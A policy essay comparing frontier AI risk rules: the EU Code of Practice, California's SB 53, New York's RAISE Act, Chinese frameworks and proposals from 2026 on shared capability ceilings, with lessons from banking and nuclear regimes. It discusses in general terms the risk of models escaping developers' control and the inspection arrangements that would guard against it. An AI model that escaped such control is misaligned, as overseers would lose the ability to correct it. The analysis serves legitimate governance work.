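METR revised its template Framework in November 2025 to cover California's SB 53 as well as the Code. The new version adds a second cyber tier, for models that succeed half the time at tasks that take a median expert 40 hours. Its notes match clauses of SB 53 to steps in the Code.

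The Code and California's law match closely on thresholds, safeguards and outside testing. On whether to accept a risk, METR's template cites the Californian clause on reviewing safeguards before deployment. Under the template, the company also commits not to proceed if risks are unacceptable, which the Code requires but the Californian clause doesn't.

A company could therefore produce most of the paperwork for both laws from a template that METR itself believes doesn't reduce risks to acceptable levels.

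### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to implement, publish and follow their own frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

The bill that the legislature first passed went further and would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *Simple summary of AI safety laws* notes that it would also have let the attorney general block a model. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version replaced much of that text with wording similar to California's. The ban on deployment, and with it the duty not to proceed, seems to have disappeared in the process. New York thus took its approach mostly from another American state.

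New York created something like a supervisor. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. Kodama and Chen add that New York requires more detailed frameworks than California does. New York would come closer to the EU model if the office used its powers to ask developers why they chose their thresholds, but Congress could override the state laws first.

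### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) provides the best evidence for the rest of the world. It covers the EU and 19 countries with no frontier AI developer, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the UK. It does not cover the United States or China.

The researchers read the original laws, guidance, strategies and bills, and coded each relevant provision separately. They recorded that a jurisdiction had no rule on a subject only after completing a predefined search. They also asked outside experts to check the results. By 30 July 2026 they had found 101 relevant documents.

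Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one provision on assessing systemic risk. This count includes guidance and bills that have not passed, and nearly half of the provisions assign the assessment to a public authority. Only the EU, South Korea, Brazil and Australia have binding provisions, and only those of the EU and South Korea apply to the companies that develop models. Brazil's rules, for example, cover courts that use AI and people who distribute synthetic campaign material.

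Like Article 55 without the Code, South Korea's law requires developers to assess and manage risks but doesn't specify when a risk becomes unacceptable. It also covers fewer models, because a model must be trained with more than 10^26 operations and meet two further conditions, on how advanced it is and how severe its risks are. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would face the EU's strictest duties but fall outside South Korea's.

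Schwab and colleagues do not separately count duties to make a go or no-go decision, but in their comparison of rules on loss of control, only the Code contains an obligation not to proceed. The other examples are an Emirati ban on AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people, limits on self-replication in New South Wales, and human approval for critical actions in India. The study found no prohibition in the sample that takes effect at a defined level of capability.

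Testing rules have a similar gap. The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it, but most of those that name a type of test don't specify what counts as failing. A government could let developers set their own criteria for failing, as the EU does, but it would have to require them to set some.

Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds, so the others couldn't enforce a no-go decision. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit and can't compel the companies to change anything. A smaller country that wanted the Commission's powers would have less leverage, because companies could more easily leave its market and the US government objects to foreign rules for American AI companies.

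These results describe what the texts require, but practice can be stricter. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". The researchers also based their categories partly on the AI Act, which makes the EU's approach look more complete than it might under neutral categories.

### China

The closest Chinese counterpart to the Code's tiers is probably the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. The laboratory is a state-backed institute that develops its own models, and Concordia AI is a Beijing-based AI safety organisation.

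The framework uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark intolerable risk. Below the yellow line, a developer can deploy a model with routine monitoring. Between the two lines, it should strengthen its safeguards and control how people can use the model. Beyond the red line, it should suspend development, deployment or both.

The framework is stricter than the final Code in one way, because it specifies a level at which a developer should stop. A model's zone also depends on where people will use it and who might misuse it, so the same model could fall into different zones depending on who has access.

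The framework's red and yellow lines come from the organizations that wrote it, one of which is a developer, and not from the state. The framework is voluntary, and no regulator has to approve how a company applies it. When the laboratory tested leading models in mid-2025, it placed none beyond a red line, though most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion. METR lists twelve companies that have published a frontier safety policy, and none of them is Chinese.

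Unlike the EU, China sets official pass marks for chatbots, but not for catastrophic risk. Developers must put many public chatbots through a security assessment and register them with the authorities. Requirements that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 call for acceptable answers to at least 90% of sampled test questions and refusals of at least 95% of the questions a chatbot should refuse. These tests mainly concern prohibited content, discrimination and similar harms.

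### Technical standards

Standards could also spread the Code's approach without any other government copying the law. METR's template suggests that companies take security measures from RAND, a research organisation, and NIST, the American standards agency, and cites one of the Code's recitals as support. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards. A company could therefore use one good standard for testing cyber capabilities in both the EU and California.

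A standard would spread the method more easily than a common level of acceptable risk. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework explicitly doesn't prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, and ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, also leaves that decision to each organisation. A company that followed both could measure its risks well and still accept far more risk than its competitors.

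Aviation guidance shows that a technical document can set a numerical risk limit, but regulators back that guidance and can refuse to certify an aircraft. A voluntary AI standard with the same limit would need a government or a major customer to require it. No harmonised European standard for general-purpose models exists yet, so setting a limit through a standard remains mostly a possibility even in the EU.

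### One framework for every market

Companies may do more than governments to spread the Code if they find it easier to follow one set of rules everywhere. Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing views on whether companies will do so. Christoph argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full documentation, because extra paperwork is cheap compared with building the model. Iradukunda argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so separate versions for each market would be expensive.

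Only some safeguards adopted for the EU also protect customers elsewhere. If a provider removes dangerous material from the training data or trains the model to refuse certain requests, customers in Brazil get the same protection as customers in France. The provider can much more easily vary filters, identity checks and release dates by country. It could keep a model off the EU market under Measure 4.2 while selling it elsewhere.

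That would not fully protect Europeans, because someone outside the EU could still use the model to attack a European power grid or to help make a pathogen that spreads to Europe. The same risk remains if a provider sells a model with strict filters in the EU and without them elsewhere. It would be difficult to convince the AI Office that the model's systemic risks were acceptable if the provider counted only misuse by customers in the EU.

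A shared framework could also make the Code's duty not to proceed enforceable under California law. If a company publishes one framework for both the Code and SB 53 that promises to hold back models with unacceptable risk, California can fine the company for breaking that promise. OpenAI's shared framework refers only to "acceptable levels" of risk, which would be hard to enforce. A company with more precise criteria would be more exposed to fines, but it could avoid this by adding a sentence that limits the promise to the EU.

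## Whether the Code helps or hinders a shared international limit

A model that its provider keeps off the EU market can still harm Europeans if someone uses it elsewhere. To prevent this, the EU would need other states to agree to a shared limit on AI risk or capability that applies to every developer. Most of all, it would need the United States and China to agree, because companies there build most of the leading models.

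The Code could prepare companies for a shared international limit by getting them used to risk tiers, safety margins and a duty to stop. It could also hinder one if each company develops its own scale and doesn't want to give it up. It probably helps more than it hinders, because the EU could add a common scale to the Code much faster than states could build a system of tiers and reports from nothing.

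### What the 2026 proposals would fix

States could agree on a process, such as testing every model before release. They could also agree on a level of capability that no model may exceed, or on a level of risk, such as a maximum yearly chance of a catastrophe. The main proposals from autumn 2026 cover processes and capabilities, but none would set a level of risk.

Finland and Norway want an international body to monitor frontier AI. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Ursula von der Leyen signed the call as president of the European Commission. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reports that 26 countries supported it by 25 September, but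 not the United States or China.

The call doesn't specify the thresholds or what states should do once they meet. Requiring states to meet is much weaker than requiring them to stop, but they would still have to agree on the thresholds that trigger a meeting, and agreeing on thresholds would be the hardest part of setting a capability ceiling.

Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, went further on process in November. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), they promised a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, "building on existing frameworks", including the G7's Hiroshima process. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration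 lacks enforcement power. The United States, China and Google did not sign it.

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have agreed on less. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither government has published a threshold for this principle or a way to check compliance. Within the United States, Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reports that AI companies signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves after a White House meeting in September.

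### Perplexity as a common unit

OpenAI's proposal comes closest to a real ceiling. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each limit, a company would have to show adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

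OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. If it typically gives the correct piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 2.1 for a perplexity of 8.

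Companies would still need common rules for measuring perplexity, because they split text into pieces (tokens) differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 40. One company splits the passage into 20 tokens, so its loss per token is 2.0 and its perplexity is e^2.0, or about 7.4. The other splits it into 25 tokens, so its loss per token is 1.6 and its perplexity is about 5.0. The second model looks better only because its company split the passage into more tokens. A fair limit would have to measure loss per character, using the same text for every model, and none of the models could have trained on that text.

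Anthropic replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, companies can easily game it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Loss reflects only pretraining, the first stage of training, which comes before reinforcement learning. Two models with the same loss could therefore succeed at 30% and 70% of a set of hacking tasks. A cyber tier under the Code that began at 50% would separate them, but a perplexity limit would not.

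Perplexity has an advantage over the computing threshold in the AI Act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who considers it a better basis for pacing than computation alone, since much recent progress seems to come from using computation more efficiently. A company that learned to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computation could avoid a computing threshold but not a perplexity limit.

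Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate computing power. States could use these figures to see that a company is approaching a ceiling, but the figures don't measure how dangerous a particular model is.

OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Under the Code, a provider could decide for itself where to set the limit, but someone with authority over all the companies would have to settle the other two questions.

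### How the Code could get in the way

The biggest obstacle to a shared limit is that providers' tiers have no common unit. If one company defines its cyber tiers by success at hacking tasks and another by how much an attack would cost, states can't tell whose model is more dangerous, let alone set one limit for both. The common scale in the Code's second draft would have reduced this problem.

International proposals could add to the confusion. Ziosi and colleagues warn that separate initiatives on frontier AI risk may duplicate work and diverge over which methods apply where, unless there is a joint effort to identify what is still unresolved. A company might soon have to report its EU tiers, its perplexity and results in the Paris format, with no agreed way to convert between them.

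Confidentiality makes this harder to fix. The AI Office can read every Signatory's criteria, but the public and foreign governments mostly can't. Even an evaluator with unusually good access may be unable to share what it learns. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it wanted to remove details that could help other developers move faster.

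That is a reasonable concern, and it would be stronger if the audience included rival governments. But states are unlikely to accept a burdensome limit based on evidence they cannot see. According to Schwab and colleagues, the research institute Chatham House argues that meaningful global coordination is blocked while private companies hold the data on what models can do. It expects this to change only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where states can build on existing institutions.

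Companies and regulators may also become attached to the criteria they already have. A provider that has built its tests, filters and release schedule around its own tiers would have to redo much of that work for a shared limit. The AI Office might also be reluctant to support a limit that would forbid models whose risks it had let pass as acceptable. There is little evidence of this in AI yet, since the Code is less than two years old, but something similar happened in banking.

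### Adding up acceptable risks

Under the Code, companies assess systemic risk one model at a time. In Measure 4.1, "overall systemic risk" means the combined risk from the model under assessment. Nobody has to add up the risks from different models, even when the same company makes them.

As in the earlier example, ten providers that each accept an independent one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe together create a chance of about 1% (1 − 0.999^10). The total grows quickly with more models and more years:

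| Number of models and yearly risk from each | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 models, 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 30 models, 1 in 1,000 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 10 models, 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The risks may not be independent, however, because companies train their models in similar ways and could all make the same mistake. Failures would then tend to happen together, which would lower the chance of at least one catastrophe to below 1% but raise the chance of several at once.

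Whether it makes sense to add up the risks from different models also depends on the type of risk. For loss of control, adding them is a reasonable starting point, because each model could escape its developer's control separately. For cyberattacks, adding them may count the same danger several times. A criminal gang needs only one model and will look for the one with the weakest safeguards, so the total risk may depend more on the least careful provider than on the number of providers.

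This problem would exist even if companies had no acceptance criteria, so the Code doesn't create it. But the Code could hide it if governments assumed that the total risk from ten models is acceptable because each model's risk is.

### How the Code could help

States may never agree on how much catastrophic risk is tolerable. One government might accept a one in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe while another insists on one in 100,000. They could still agree that a company must not release a model that can attack a power grid by itself until strong filters and tight access controls are in place. They could also agree to allow for errors in testing and to stop if the safeguards fail. The Code already contains these elements, and its Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

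A company that has worked this way for a few years would also find a shared ceiling less disruptive. It would already have people who run the tests, executives who are used to holding back a model, and written conditions for resuming, so the ceiling would mostly replace one number in an existing procedure.

Agreement might then come gradually. Schwab and colleagues describe a view among practitioners that the most realistic route is "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments turn into shared assessments, similar standards and market expectations that work like regulation. The Seoul commitments, which became part of the Code and influenced companies' frameworks elsewhere, are some evidence for this. But although companies converged on having thresholds, they set them at different levels.

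Model Reports could help with the thresholds. Under Measure 7.3 in the European Commission's text, the provider must give test results and show how its model's scores compare with those of humans, where applicable. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers elicit as much capability from the model as they can. Finally, it must outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how its more advanced models may differ.

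Suppose the AI Office collects 30 such reports over two years and finds that most providers strengthen their cyber safeguards when a model succeeds at between 35% and 50% of comparable tasks. It could then propose 40% as a common trigger and cite the reports as evidence that companies can work with it. The six-month plans would also show which companies were likely to reach the trigger next.

A common level based on companies' current practice would only work if the tasks were comparable, and the Code doesn't require that. It would also reflect what companies currently find convenient, which may be too risky. It would be a starting point for negotiation, and states would still have to decide whether it was strict enough.

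### Openings in the text

Three passages in the Code could connect it to an international limit without an amendment, but none requires providers to accept such a limit.

The Code's most direct way to support a shared international limit is Measure 1.1(2)(d). It requires a provider to describe in its Framework whether, and by what process, input from "external actors, including governments" influences its decisions to proceed with a model. For example, a provider could write that it will not release a model above a certain capability until the body proposed by Finland and Norway has met to discuss it. If the provider released one anyway, the AI Office could point to the provider's own Framework. But a provider would equally satisfy the measure by writing that governments have no influence.

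Signatories recognise in recital (d) that they "may be able to rely on international standards" where these cover the same ground as the Code. If an international standard defined cyber tiers, providers could adopt them for Measure 4.1, and their Frameworks would become comparable. But the recital's wording is tentative, and it doesn't require anyone to use a standard. For security against theft, by contrast, the Code requires providers to report how far their measures align with existing standards. A revised Code could add the same requirement for acceptance criteria.

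Measure 2.1 is binding but narrower. When a provider lists the risks its model might pose, it must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the AI Act's scientific panel and other initiatives the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The measure gives as an example the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments have since renamed. The Paris signatories want this network to help make test results comparable.

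This can affect how much risk a provider accepts as well as which risks it considers, because Measure 4.1 requires the provider to take the information it gathered at this earlier stage into account when it decides whether its model is acceptable. If the network found that models above a certain test score let novices carry out serious attacks, and the AI Office endorsed the network as a source, a provider that had set its tier at a much higher score would have to explain why it disagreed. This is probably the most useful opening, because the AI Office can use it without waiting for a treaty or for providers to volunteer.

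### What banking and nuclear power suggest

Banking and nuclear power have international arrangements that delegate important judgments to lower levels. Unlike most of the AI proposals, these arrangements include the United States and China.

| | Who sets the acceptable level | Who measures the risk | What other countries see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel banking rules | An international committee | The larger banks, with their regulator's permission | Published comparisons of banks' results and reviews of national rules |
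| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Each country | Plant operators, under a national regulator | A national report that other countries question every three years |
| The Code | Each provider | The provider, usually with outside evaluators | Published summaries, where necessary |

#### Basel: a public level and private models

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank regulators, sets common rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses. The rules have no legal force until members adopt them at home. Under the 2004 version, larger banks could estimate for themselves how likely each borrower was to default and, in the most advanced version, how much they would lose if it did. They put these estimates into a public formula with a fixed confidence level of 99.9%, which meant that a year's loan losses were meant to exceed a bank's capital only about once in 1,000 years.

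Banks produced very different results despite the common formula. In 2013 the Committee published a comparison in which 32 large banks had assessed the same borrowers. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky each one was. For the most extreme banks, replacing their estimates with the median would have changed a 10% capital ratio by up to two percentage points.

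AI providers will probably differ at least as much as banks do. Banks can at least check their estimates against records of past defaults, and the Committee still found wide variation. Providers might agree that one model is more dangerous than another, but their estimates of the danger could still differ tenfold.

The Committee's remedy in 2017 was an output floor. A bank may still use its own models, but the total it reports for its risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, adjusted for risk) can't fall below 72.5% of the standard method's total. If a bank's own models give €50 billion and the standard method gives €100 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 8%, it needs €5.8 billion in capital instead of €4 billion.

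The dispute over the floor is also the best evidence that once regulators let banks measure their own risk, it is hard to take that power back. European regulators, many of whose banks relied heavily on their own models, resisted a strict floor and delayed the agreement by most of a year. The Committee then gave banks until 2028 to meet the floor in full, 24 years after it had published the rules that let them use such models for loans. This difficulty is a good reason to make AI tests comparable early.

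The Basel Committee also had to address the combined risk from many banks. Its earlier rules mostly judged each bank by itself, but the 2008 crisis showed that the whole system could be fragile even when each bank looked safe. The Committee later required the largest banks to hold extra capital because their failure would do the most damage to the rest of the system. A similar rule for AI could require a wider safety margin for the most widely used models.

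The Code delegates more to AI providers than Basel did to banks. Banks measured their own risk against a public level, whereas AI providers also choose the level. Even a shared ceiling would not be enough if providers could still measure their models' risk however they liked.

#### The nuclear convention: duties without a number

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, sets no limit on the probability of an accident. Member countries must license nuclear plants, keep the regulator separate from bodies that promote nuclear power, and report on safety every three years. Other members read the reports and ask questions, but there is no penalty for a poor answer.

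The convention contains a form of the duty to stop. If a country joined with an existing plant that it could not bring up to an adequate standard, it was supposed to plan to shut the plant down as soon as practically possible. It could consider energy needs and economic costs when choosing the date. Although that exception is generous, the rule supports the idea that states can agree on a duty to stop without first agreeing on a number.

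Almost 20 years of shared duties and peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety had not led to a stricter treaty, even after the Fukushima accident. Switzerland responded to the accident by proposing an amendment that would have set stricter aims for preventing large releases of radiation, including at existing plants. A conference in 2015 could not agree on it, and the countries adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The EU had put a similar aim into its own binding law the year before.

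Yet nuclear experts did produce a common number outside the treaty. In 1988 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency recommended that severe damage to a reactor core should happen no more than about once in 10,000 years of operation at existing plants, and once in 100,000 at new ones. The group could do this because engineers had spent more than a decade calculating such probabilities with similar methods. For AI, the nearest equivalent to those calculations would be Model Reports that can be compared with one another, and the scientific panel or the network of AI institutes could recommend a common limit.

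Under the convention, a nuclear operator needs a licence, so a public authority in each country decides whether its plant is safe enough. The Code leaves the equivalent decision to companies. If regulators in every country did the same, they would have much less to compare in a peer review.

### A shared ceiling above providers' criteria

The Code can be combined with a shared international limit. States would agree on a limit that no developer may cross without their permission. Below it, each provider would continue to write its own criteria under the Code and could be as strict as it liked.

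Cyber offence is the natural place to start, since it's the easiest of the four specified risks to measure. Here is an example with invented figures:

1. States set the ceiling at a success rate of 70% on a common set of hacking tasks.
2. One provider requires extra safeguards from 40% and another from 60%. Both are allowed, because both act before the ceiling.
3. A third provider had planned to wait until 90%. It must now stop at 70%.
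4. When a developer expects to reach 70%, it notifies the other states through its own government, and they meet to decide what safeguards would justify going further.

This ceiling limits a capability. Limiting the chance of a catastrophe directly would be better, but nobody can yet estimate that chance well enough for loss of control. The existing proposals and the Code's tiers also concern capabilities, so a capability ceiling gives states more to build on. The weakness is that ten models just below the ceiling would together create more risk than one, so states would have to lower the ceiling or require stronger safeguards as more developers approached it.

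If estimates improved, states could agree on a limit for total risk and divide it among developers. A limit of one in 1,000 a year, split equally among ten developers, would give each about one in 10,000. States could give an eleventh developer a share by keeping some of the total in reserve or by reducing everyone else's share. Large companies would argue for shares based on size, and smaller countries might want a share for developers they don't have yet. These disputes would be difficult, but at present companies determine the total risk without intending to.

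#### What it would need

The first requirement is a common test and a public body to run it. A provider's own results could then be subject to a floor, like the output floor in banking. Suppose a company reports a success rate of 55%, and a public institute gets 80% from the same model. If the rule were that a model's score could be no lower than 90% of the institute's result, this model would score 72% and be above the ceiling. The company could keep using its own tests for everything else, but it could not get under the ceiling by testing badly.

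States would also need to exchange confidential information. Article 78 of the AI Act restricts this but lets the Commission share such information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. An agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute would be a realistic start. An agreement with China would be much harder, but a monitoring body could tell every state whether a model had crossed the ceiling without revealing how it works.

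Somebody would have to decide when to raise the ceiling. OpenAI's idea of loosening limits as safeguards improve makes sense, because a permanent ceiling would block useful models long after people had learned to control them. But companies shouldn't decide this alone, since they gain most from a higher ceiling. Palumbo's argument suggests the decision belongs to the EU legislature.

The hardest requirement for a shared limit is American and Chinese participation. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that international instruments can't bind a US government that considers control over its own AI industry strategically essential. Both governments belong to the Basel Committee and the nuclear convention, which shows that they can accept common rules on a strategic industry. But neither arrangement lets foreigners stop an American bank or reactor, while a ceiling on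 AI would require the US government to stop an American company in a close race.

AI companies may now make a shared limit easier to reach. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious developers fall behind, and says that pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September hurt its competitive position. A company that would stop anyway has a good reason to want its rivals to stop too. The EU could offer some encouragement by barring models above the ceiling from its market, whichever country they come from.

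Restricting market access wouldn't be enough to prevent loss of control, however, because a company can use a model internally for months without selling it. The limit would have to cover training and internal use, and inspectors would need access to both. A treaty would have to require every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has agreed to do. But developers would not choose these evaluators, who could tell other states if a model exceeded the limit.
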